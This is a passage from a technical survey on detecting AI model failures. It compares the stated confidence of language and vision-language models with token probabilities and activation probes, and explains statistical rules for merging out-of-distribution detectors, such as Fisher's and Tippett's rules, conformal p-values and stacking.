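Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether a model would know the answer. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit that work with showing that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted suitably, but their own results are more mixed. They gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. The best two had Brier scores of 0.103,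 about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

### How well stated confidence ranks answers

Stated confidence from recent frontier models usually ranks right answers above wrong ones, but with many exceptions. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about land change in four decades of satellite images and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. The AUROC of this confidence was 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.79 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash. The models also used the scale very differently, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. Gemini 3 Flash reported at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. The two Claude models reported at least 0.9 in fewer than 5% of their runs and were right in all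 of those.

A model's stated confidence can be far too high and still help predict which problems it will solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then attempt them. It resolved nine (10.3%) of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, against an average stated chance of 61.7%. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every problem would score. But the AUROC was 0.714, and the model resolved 23.5% of the problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 7.1% of the rest. With only nine successes, these figures are rough. Selecting problems by the model's own ratings probably inflated the overconfidence, because the problems a model rates highest will include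 many that it has overrated.

Models are not always overconfident on hard tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 16.9% of the time and stated an average confidence of 14.9%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time but stated 43%.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six laboratories and found that they stated confidence above 80% in 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%). Stated confidence could still help separate right answers from wrong ones if the right answers scored even higher. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room to rank them.

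A high AUROC may also be based on very few errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5's confidence had an AUROC of 0.919 on 108 medical questions, but the model made only six mistakes (94.4% accuracy). GPT-5.5 made none, so its AUROC was undefined.

Smaller open models did worse in a much larger test. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 answers from six models that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. Averaged over models and test datasets, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.603 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.279.

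An operator who keeps records of past results can correct some of the error in a model's stated confidence. The method of Zhang and colleagues finds 50 earlier tasks that resemble the new one and on which the model stated a similar confidence, then calculates the share it got right. If the model states 90% confidence but got only 60% of those tasks right, the estimate is 60%. The method then shows the model its record, asks for a revised confidence and averages the two numbers. Across nine benchmarks and four models, it ranked answers at least as well as agreement among ten sampled answers did in 23 of 24 comparisons, while generating only one answer. It still requires someone to grade the earlier tasks.

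### Self-reports and probes on the same questions

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) compared P(True) with token probabilities and probes on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. "Token probability" is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the probe uses the activations at the final token.

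| Model and dataset | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B, TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.530 | 0.706 |
| Fanar1-9B, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.672 | 0.739 |
| Fanar1-9B, mathematics | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.537 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.736 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.635 | 0.664 | 0.703 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.728 |
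| Gemma3-12B, TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.631 | 0.810 |
| Gemma3-12B, mathematics | 0.683 | 0.779 | 0.834 |

The probe came first in eight of the nine rows, and P(True) beat the token probability in only three. The differences are largest on TruthfulQA, where a popular misconception can lead the model to assign a high probability to a wrong answer. A trained classifier can still use differences in the activations there to help tell right answers from wrong ones.

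Stated confidence does even worse in some small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), it was close to chance, while probes reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. Instruction-tuned models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) mostly repeated a few high values on scientific questions, whether or not their answers were right. Rescaling can't fix that, because answers with the same stated confidence would still get the same score.

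*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes had lower calibration error when they used activations from after the answer instead of before it. Middle layers, typically 16 to 24, worked best, and calibration often got worse in the final layers.

### Shifted data and misleading context

Blurring or darkening photographs is a simple way to test whether a model's confidence falls with its accuracy. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small VLMs 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and degraded the photographs in six ways at three strengths. The average confidence stated by one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On the darkest photographs, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, while its stated confidence fell by 0.03.

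The average token probability was a better signal than stated confidence in milder conditions. Under strong glare, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for stated confidence. But most of these results rest on few errors, and the undamaged photographs produced only one. On the darkest photographs, which produced 78 errors, the AUROC was 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence, too close to tell apart with 100 images. Calibrating on undamaged photographs cut the ECE on them from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on the darkest ones from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers. A simple brightness measurement would flag the darkest photographs, which neither confidence signal does.

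Agreement among answers can also fail under shift. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text, then moved them to news and tweets. For a small generative model, agreement was better calibrated than token probability, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12 against 0.36 to 0.41. But on both kinds of new text, accuracy dropped in the group of answers with the highest agreement, where it should have been best. The model sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time. The ranking of signals also changed under shift. The maximum softmax probability of an encoder model (one that labels text without generating any) had an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. The generative model's token probability for the extracted name had a lower AUROC on familiar text, 0.801, but a higher one on news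 (0.690) and tweets (0.721).

A false statement in the prompt can lower a model's uncertainty while making its answer wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla took questions that their models mostly answered correctly and added passages that another model had rewritten to mislead. On questions where the models switched to mostly wrong answers, the models' token-level uncertainty generally fell. The effect was strongest in Gemma3-12B. An operator who relied on that uncertainty would have trusted the wrong answers more than the earlier correct ones. This matters for systems that feed search results or other models' output into the prompt.

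Probes have their own trouble with new data, because they learn from examples of a particular task. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), probes improved calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions. Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, tried to make probes more portable by giving them less detail. They turned each layer's activations into a probability distribution p and measured how much every pair of layers differed:

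S_ij = D(p_i ‖ p_j) = Σ p_i log(p_i / p_j), summed over the activations.

A network with 32 layers gives a table of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers, and a second classifier uses them to predict correctness. On the dataset used for training, the classifier did about as well as an ordinary probe. On other datasets, it gained up to 2.9 percentage points on a ranking measure and up to 21 points on the Brier score. The larger Brier gain suggests that a change of task degrades an ordinary probe's probabilities more than its ranking. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *From Signals to Transfer* that raw activations are hard to beat on familiar data, while compressed features are more robust when the data changes.

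Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested only on datasets that their probes had not seen in training. The best method that used activations had an AUROC of 0.659, somewhat better than the model's stated confidence, at 0.603. A classifier that used only the text of the model's reasoning did slightly better than both, at 0.672. The probes' advantage over self-reports therefore shrinks on new tasks, and it may be possible to get the same advantage without access to activations.

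### Questions about missing or irrelevant images

Vision-language models often answer questions about images they were not given. *Mirage* (Asadi et al., 2026) found that frontier models readily described such images in detail, including signs of disease. One model ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without access to any X-rays. The paper calls this mirage reasoning. It can produce correct answers because the wording of a question often hints at the answer. An operator can look for it by removing the image and checking whether the answer changes. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the same comparison to label answers.

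*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 image-question pairs from ten domains, including pathology, chest X-rays and scanned documents. Each question was paired with the right image, a different image from the same domain, an image from another domain, and a black image. A model should decline to answer unless it has the right image. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined, and the weakest models answered all of them. Miah and colleagues also asked each model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. By that self-report, Opus 4.8 wrongly accepted only about 15% of the unsuitable images, but BLIP2, a small older model, still accepted all of them.

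They compared several signals for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by how well each separated suitable images from unsuitable ones.

| Signal | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's classification of the image | One answer | 0.824 |
| Agreement between two prompts | Two answers | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | Eleven answers | 0.606 |
| Probe, best layer | Activations, labelled examples | 0.903 |
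| Probe, layer 7 | Activations, labelled examples | 0.813 |
| Match between image and question in a separate CLIP model | No answer from the VLM | 0.825 |

Only some rows include the black images, so small differences between rows mean little. Agreement and semantic entropy did poorly because a model that ignores the image and answers from the question alone may give the same answer every time. The probe did best, but only with a well-chosen layer.

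The last row is the researchers' own method. At each layer of CLIP, it finds the ten image patches most similar to the question and averages their similarities. The score is then

0.5 × final similarity + 0.25 × late-layer average + 0.15 × gain + 0.1 × slope,

where the final similarity compares the whole image with the question, the gain is the late-layer average minus the early-layer average, and the slope is the trend across layers. The method works for any VLM because it doesn't use the VLM at all. However, it was no better than chance (0.497) at spotting a wrong chest X-ray in one X-ray dataset, where the wrong image looks much like the right one and fits the question about as well.

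A model's confidence can become less reliable even when an image is replaced with a reasonable substitute. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with detailed text descriptions, which raised a vision-language model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.254. Accuracy fell, but confidence stayed high. Generating a new image from the description and giving it to the model restored much of its normal behaviour.

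### Independent information or a restatement

A self-report helps an operator who already has token probabilities, activations and image statistics only if it contains information that these signals lack. A good AUROC doesn't show that it does. If a model reported its token probability rounded to the nearest 10%, the report would rank answers almost as well as the token probability, but adding it to a combiner that already uses the token probability would add no information.

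A model's stated confidence probably reflects more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. On TriviaQA, six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the token just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers transplanted these activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The model apparently evaluates an answer as soon as it is complete and retrieves the result when asked for its confidence.

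But the variation in stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain may be noise or bias, which may not help predict errors. Zhang and colleagues, summarising research of this kind, conclude that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to its answer than on whether the answer is correct. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that changing parts of a vision-language model's written reasoning often barely changed its stated confidence in what it saw. Training the model for better calibration made that confidence even less sensitive to such changes.

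Two studies also suggest that models have little private knowledge of their own errors. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two large models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict each other's correctness as well as their own. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with probes on three smaller models. A probe on one model's activations predicted another model's success about as well as a probe on the other model's own activations. This is partly because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the remaining questions, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A self-report could therefore carry some private information about remembered facts, but the experiment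 doesn't measure how much of it reaches the confidence the model states.

The direct test is to predict correctness twice, first from the other signals s alone and then with the self-report r added:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b·s

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b·s + c·r.

If the second model predicts no better on new answers, the self-report adds nothing to that combination of signals. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, ran a test of this form on Gemma 3 27B. Adding stated confidence to token probability raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.832, and activations improved on both. However, they were predicting the model's own yes-or-no verdict on its answer, not whether the answer was correct, and the model approved 68% of its wrong answers. For predicting correctness, stated confidence and token probability had similar AUROCs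 on their own (0.74 and 0.76).

Miah and colleagues came closer to what an operator needs, although their target was whether the image suited the question. They trained a combiner on one VLM and tested it on 13 others, where it classified 85.3% of inputs correctly with the self-report as an input and 84.6% without it. The self-report mattered more when the image was wrong but came from the same domain. On these images, the self-report and the CLIP score each had an AUROC of about 0.74 alone, while the full combination reached 0.876, with the self-report as its most important input.

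## Combining detectors without examples of failure

The tests at the end of the last section fitted a formula to inputs that someone had already marked as right or wrong. An operator who has just installed a network rarely has such records, but usually has normal data, meaning inputs of the kind the network handles well. Normal data shows how each signal behaves when nothing is wrong. The operator can use this to merge several signals and control the false alarm rate, but cannot tell from it which signals will react to future failures.

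### Why raw scores do not add up

Suppose one detector returns Mahalanobis distances that vary by about 500 among normal images, and another returns a softmax score that varies by about 0.1. If we add the two scores, the second detector has almost no influence on the sum. Scores may also run in opposite directions. For example, a high energy is a sign of failure, but so is a low softmax probability.

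The usual remedy is to standardise each score by subtracting its mean on normal data and dividing by its standard deviation. Dadalto and colleagues object that this equalises the scores' averages and spreads but not the shapes of their distributions. For a detector whose scores follow a bell curve, about 1 normal image in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the mean. For a detector whose scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, about 1 in 55 does. A standardised score of 3 is therefore much stronger evidence from the first detector than from the second.

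Scores on the same scale can still cancel out when added. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) describes two independent scores that each follow a standard normal distribution on ordinary data. If an unfamiliar input raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, the sum has the same distribution as on ordinary data. A test on the sum with a 5% false alarm rate catches only 5% of such inputs, however large the shift. Two separate tests at 2.5% each catch about 85% of them if each score shifts by three standard deviations. But when both scores rise by one standard deviation, the test on the sum catches 41% and the separate tests catch 31%. Without examples of failure, the operator can't know which case to expect.

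### From several scores to one p-value

Ranking each score against those of normal inputs, as described earlier, removes the differences in units and shape. With a calibration set of n normal inputs, each detector's p-value for a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (1 + n),

where high scores are the suspicious ones. If 39 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is 40/1,000 = 0.04. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. The added 1 prevents p-values of exactly 0, which, as Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, point out, would trigger an alarm at any threshold. It also means that 99 calibration images can never give a p-value below 0.01.

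The operator then merges the k p-values into one. Four classical rules do this in different ways:

- Fisher: F = −2 Σ ln p_i. If the detectors are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom on normal data.
- Stouffer: Z = Σ z_i / √k, where z_i is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p_i. If the detectors are independent, Z is itself standard normal.
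- Tippett: merged p = 1 − (1 − p_min)^k, where p_min is the smallest p-value. This also assumes independence.
- Bonferroni: merged p = k × p_min, or 1 if that is smaller. This keeps false alarms below the chosen rate whether or not the detectors are independent.

Take three detectors that give an image p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30. Fisher's statistic is

F = −2 (ln 0.04 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.30) = 6.44 + 5.99 + 2.41 = 14.84.

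With six degrees of freedom, the merged p-value is 0.022, which raises an alarm at a 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction gives 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, which does not. The table adds a second image, for which one detector gives a very low p-value and the other two give unremarkable ones.

| Rule | 0.04, 0.05, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.60, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.022 | 0.090 |
| Stouffer | 0.012 | 0.186 |
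| Tippett | 0.115 | 0.030 |
| Bonferroni | 0.120 | 0.030 |

Fisher and Stouffer raise an alarm only for the first image because they add up moderate evidence from several detectors. Tippett and Bonferroni raise one only for the second because they use only the smallest p-value. Stouffer is the least suited to catching a failure that only one detector flags, because a p-value above 0.5 from another detector gives a negative z_i and cancels part of the evidence. Converting scores to p-values puts them on a common scale, but the merging rule still determines whether signals can cancel.

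### Correcting for overlapping detectors

Detectors that examine the same image are rarely independent. An unusually dark but harmless X-ray may get a high score from all of them, and Fisher's rule then counts the same oddity several times. In the extreme case, merging three copies of a single detector with a p-value of 0.12 gives a p-value of 0.048. The merged result raises an alarm that the single detector would not, even though the copies add no information.

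Brown's correction, which dates from 1975, keeps Fisher's statistic but compares it with a different distribution. On normal data, each term −2 ln p_i has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. Positive correlation between the terms leaves the mean of F at 2k but raises its variance. Brown's method matches both by using a chi-squared distribution with k′ degrees of freedom, stretched by a factor c:

c = Var(F) / (2 × mean of F)

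k′ = 2 × (mean of F)² / Var(F).

Suppose that the terms in the first example correlate at 0.5. Each of the three pairs then adds 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 to the variance, which rises from 12 to 24. The mean is still 6, so c = 2 and k′ = 3. The operator divides 14.84 by 2 and looks up 7.42 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a merged p-value of 0.060, too high to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The threshold for F has risen from 12.59 to 15.63. An operator who ignored the correlation and kept the lower threshold would get false alarms on about 10% of normal inputs instead of 5%.

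Hartung's correction similarly adjusts Stouffer's rule for correlation, replacing √k with √(k + k(k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the z_i. If ρ is 0.5, the merged p-value in the example rises from 0.012 to 0.055, so the corrected rule no longer raises an alarm either.

Dadalto and colleagues note that Brown's correction doesn't change how Fisher's statistic ranks inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. It corrects the false alarm rate but doesn't help separate failures from normal inputs.

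Operators can also avoid these formulas by ranking a second time. They compute the merged statistic for every calibration image and rank the new image's statistic among them. If 59 of 999 calibration images have a Fisher statistic of at least 14.84, the merged p-value is 0.060, however the detectors are correlated. Haroush and colleagues apply this approach to the many p-values from a single network. They merge the p-values of the channels within each layer, rank the result, merge across layers and rank again. For the last ranking they use images held out of training, because the network's activations on training images may differ from those on new images.

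Both remedies rely on correlations among normal inputs. Two detectors may be almost independent there and still miss the same failures.

### A guarantee on false alarms

A new normal input has at most a 5% chance of getting a conformal p-value of 0.05 or less. This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the false alarm rate for the one set the operator has can be higher. With 99 calibration images, about one set in six gives a true false alarm rate above 7%, while almost none does with 4,999 images.

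Magesh and colleagues therefore designed a rule with a guarantee for the calibration set that the operator actually has. It adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false findings when testing many hypotheses. The operator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p_(1) to p_(k), and raises an alarm if, for at least one position i,

p_(i) ≤ α × i / (k × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)).

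Here α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ. Summing the fractions keeps this guarantee valid for any dependence between detectors. The margin ε allows for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance. A smaller ε makes the rule more sensitive but requires more calibration images.

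This protection makes the rule strict. For the image with p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30, the three limits at α = 0.05 are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, even before the margin ε lowers them. Every p-value is above its limit, so the rule raises no alarm. With 11 detectors, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, a detector needs a p-value of about 0.0015 to raise an alarm on its own, which requires at least 664 calibration images.

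The guarantee covers only false alarms because, as Magesh and colleagues explain, nobody can guarantee a detection rate without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. The guarantee also assumes that future normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so even a harmless change of scanner can invalidate it. In their experiments, Magesh and colleagues took the calibration images from the training data, which Haroush and colleagues avoid doing for the final ranking. The measured false alarm rates still stayed below the guaranteed limit.

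The experiments used classifiers trained on small images, either from CIFAR-10 or from photographs of house numbers (SVHN). For one CIFAR-10 classifier, the rule merged 11 scores: Mahalanobis distances from five layers, the energy score, and five scores based on Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of activations in a layer occur together. At a 10% false alarm rate, the merged rule detected 97.0% to 98.0% of the images in each of four unfamiliar collections. Energy alone detected 73% to 81%, and the Mahalanobis distance from a single layer detected 83% to 91%. The benefit was more obvious with a second classifier, where energy detected 97% of the images in one collection but 42% in another, while the merged rule stayed between 94.6% and 97.8%.

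Part of the gain came from using more layers rather than different kinds of detector. For the first classifier, merging the Mahalanobis distances of five layers raised detection of unfamiliar ImageNet photographs from 85.5% to 96.9%, and adding the other six scores raised it only to 97.0%. On house numbers, however, adding those six scores raised detection from 87.9% to 97.1%. Adding detectors sometimes lowered the detection rate. For the second classifier, Mahalanobis distances and energy together detected 98.1% of the ImageNet photographs, and adding the Gram scores reduced that to 97.2%.

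### Fourteen detectors on ImageNet

In a larger comparison, "Combine and Conquer" (Dadalto and colleagues, 2024) applied 14 existing detectors to a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet. It measured how well each detector and each merging rule separated ImageNet photographs from eight collections of images with unfamiliar content. The table gives the average AUROC over all eight collections, along with the AUROCs for the hardest one (SSB-Hard, whose classes are close relatives of the familiar ones) and for a collection of textures. MaxCos measures how closely the direction of an image's feature vector matches that of a class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is an image's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole.

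| Rule or detector | Average | Hardest set | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.898 | 0.758 | 0.964 |
| Stouffer | 0.896 | 0.755 | 0.955 |
| Tippett | 0.885 | 0.748 | 0.972 |
| MaxCos | 0.884 | 0.696 | 0.984 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.835 | 0.782 | 0.827 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.696 | 0.553 | 0.884 |

Fisher's rule had the best average, 0.898, compared with 0.884 for MaxCos, the best single detector. On the hardest set, the relative Mahalanobis distance did better than Fisher's rule, 0.782 to 0.758, although it had only the tenth-best average of the 14 detectors. Tippett's rule beat Fisher's on textures, as expected, because it follows the strongest alarm and several detectors did very well on that set.

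Converting scores to p-values helped only slightly on this benchmark. A plain average of standardised scores reached 0.893, 0.005 below Fisher's rule. Most of the benefit came from using many detectors on a common scale. P-values also let an operator set a threshold with a known false alarm rate.

Results for a second classifier show more clearly why an operator without examples of failure might merge detectors. The Mahalanobis distance ranked last on the ResNet-50 but first on a large vision transformer, a different type of network, with an average of 0.968. Fisher's rule was slightly behind at 0.961. But an operator who chose the Mahalanobis distance based on that result and then used it on the ResNet-50 would have got 0.696.

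Dadalto and colleagues did better still by using examples of unfamiliar images to choose which detectors to combine, which an operator with only normal data can't do. They tried all subsets of the 14 detectors, and the best set of four reached an average of 0.914. It included a gradient-based detector that ranked second to last on its own, so it isn't safe to simply discard the weakest detectors. The best set for the hardest images reached 0.797 on those images, but it differed from the best set for easy ones.

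### Majority votes and copulas

A majority vote is simpler than any of these rules. Each detector compares its score with its own threshold, and the combiner raises an alarm if at least half of them exceed their thresholds. With three independent detectors that each have a false alarm rate of 5%, the vote has a false alarm rate of 0.7%. The operator can therefore relax the individual rates to about 13.5% and keep the overall rate at 5%. A vote works well for failures that most detectors detect, but badly when only one does. Even at the relaxed thresholds, it raises an alarm for p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30 but not for 0.01, 0.60 and 0.70.

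The copula rule uses the joint distribution of the scores. For a new input with scores y_1 to y_k, it estimates

G = probability that a normal input has s_1 ≤ y_1, s_2 ≤ y_2, … and s_k ≤ y_k,

and raises an alarm if G is high. The operator can estimate G by counting calibration inputs. Alternatively, the operator can fit a distribution to each score and join them with a copula, a formula that describes how the scores depend on each other.

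This rule takes correlation into account, but it is even less suited than Fisher's to cases where only one detector raises an alarm. G cannot exceed the smallest of the individual probabilities, so one unremarkable score keeps it low however extreme the others are. If the three detectors are independent, about 1% of normal inputs have a higher G than the image with p-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30. For the image with p-values of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.70, the share is 36%.

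*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (Novello, Prudent et al., 2024) compared both rules using 28 detectors and three sets of familiar images. In the table, "near" unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones and "far" images do not. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet. Each figure is the best AUROC from three ways of choosing which detectors to combine.

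| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Best single detector | Majority vote | Copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.933 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.804 | 0.819 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.866 | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.958 |

The copula never beat the vote by more than 0.016. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that a majority vote did far worse than their rule. On the first CIFAR-10 classifier, the vote detected 81% to 91% of unfamiliar images, while their rule detected at least 97%.

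The two results are compatible because the votes differed in size. Magesh and colleagues took a majority vote of all 11 scores, so six had to react, but many layers do not react to a given kind of image. Novello and colleagues combined at most four detectors and counted a tie as an alarm, so one detector was enough in a pair and two were enough in a group of four.

They also chose the groups by testing them on unfamiliar images, which an operator without examples of failure cannot do. They then tried choosing groups using unrelated public images in place of the unfamiliar ones, and many of the resulting groups still beat the single detectors. Adding a fifth detector brought no visible gain and sometimes lowered the AUROC.

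### Likelihood ratios, products and minimum rules since 2025

Newer work has mostly tried to keep the strengths of both Fisher's and Tippett's rules. A generalised likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed p-values are if nothing has changed with how probable they are under the alternative that fits them best. This can avoid cancellation. Suppose that one detector's score is three standard deviations above its normal mean and a second, independent detector's score is two below. Stouffer's rule adds the two and gives a merged p-value of 0.24. If the likelihood-ratio test's alternatives include only upward shifts, the best fit for the second detector is no shift, so its low score doesn't offset the first detector's high one and the merged p-value is 0.004.

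*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) applied a test of this type to scores from networks trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. It reports that the test outperforms the classical merging rules.

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony, 2025) combines scores without p-values. The method first clips or rescales the network's activations, which tends to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. It then multiplies several scores based on distances and logits, all of them high for familiar images. It doubles the product if the largest logit and the nearest class average give the image the same class. In a vision transformer, the two agreed on 90% of ImageNet images and on 43% to 66% of unfamiliar ones.

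At a 5% false alarm rate, the ensemble missed 27.6% of unfamiliar images on one ImageNet classifier, while the best single method missed 33.2%. On the vision transformer, the ensemble missed 26.1% and the best single method missed 27.1%, though single methods did better on three of the four collections. The gain also varied on smaller images. The ensemble reduced the miss rate from 38.4% to 29.0% with a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 16.5% to 15.6% with one trained on CIFAR-10.

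Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that a product of scores separates familiar from unfamiliar images at least as well as its best factor, provided that the scores vary together more on familiar images. But the proof measures separation by the gap between average scores. Multiplying a single score by ten makes that gap ten times as wide without changing the order of any two images, so the proof is weak evidence about detection. The benchmark results are better evidence, but they depend on components that had already done well on similar benchmarks, so the choice of methods relied on some knowledge of unfamiliar images.

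Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) applied the rule of Magesh and colleagues to language models in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. They generated 20 answers to each question and computed several measures of how much the answers differed, including semantic entropy and overlap in wording. They then converted these measures into conformal p-values and combined them with the rule. Across four models and two sets of questions, the combined detector performed more consistently than the individual scores, whose ranking changed with the model and dataset.

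Normal data is harder to obtain here than with images. The calibration set must contain only questions that the model answers correctly, so someone has to supply reference answers. Li and colleagues accepted a question if at least 18 of the model's 20 answers overlapped enough with the reference. Like every measure of agreement, the scores also miss the error when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and no rule for merging them can fix this.

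Merging is more promising when the detectors have different weaknesses. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) combines three image encoders trained in different ways (CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50). For each encoder, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 images estimates how probable an image's feature vector is, and improbable vectors count as suspicious. DINOv2 detected the unfamiliar object classes of CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.963, but was close to chance (0.568) on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images. The ResNet-50 scored only 0.770 on CIFAR-100 but 0.981 on the damaged images. CLIP was the best on house numbers, at 0.977.

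The combiner applies Tippett's minimum twice. Each encoder has two models, one for raw features and one for standardised features, and the combiner first takes the smaller of their p-values. The minimum of two independent p-values averages 1/3 on normal data instead of 1/2, so the combiner ranks it against calibration images to turn it back into a proper p-value. It then takes the smallest of the three encoders' p-values. The combined score reached an AUROC of at least 0.94 on house numbers, new object classes, textures and damaged images.

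Taking the minimum is reasonable because usually only one encoder reacts strongly. On normal images, the scores of different encoders correlated at only 0.17 to 0.39, compared with about 0.92 for the two models of the same encoder. Bhuyan proves that the minimum catches at least as many unfamiliar inputs as the best single encoder, but only if both use the same threshold. With three independent encoders and a threshold of 0.05, the minimum raises false alarms on about 14% of normal inputs. Reducing that to 5% requires a threshold of about 0.017, and an input whose only low p-value is 0.03 then goes undetected.

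Bhuyan also tested whether normal data can predict which encoder will be useful. Bhuyan blurred normal images and added noise to them, then ranked the six encoders by how strongly they reacted. This ranking exactly matched their ranking on the damaged test images. An operator could use this check to choose detectors without examples of real failures. However, it works only for changes that the operator can imitate, and Soliman's results on CT scans show that simulated changes can be a poor guide to real ones.

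## Training a second model to combine the signals

Fisher's rule and similar methods treat all detectors alike because normal data doesn't show which ones to trust more. With a record of right and wrong outputs, an operator can train a second model to predict failure from the detectors' scores, a method called stacking. If image brightness is unrelated to errors in the record, for example, the second model can give it a weight near zero.

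### From labelled outputs to a failure probability

Stacking takes five steps:

1. Collect outputs of the base model (the network to be monitored) and have someone mark each one as right or wrong.
2. Compute every signal for those outputs, using only inputs that the base model did not train on.
3. Fit the combiner to predict the marks from the signals.
4. Calibrate the combiner on further labelled outputs and choose an alarm threshold.
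5. Test the result on labelled outputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

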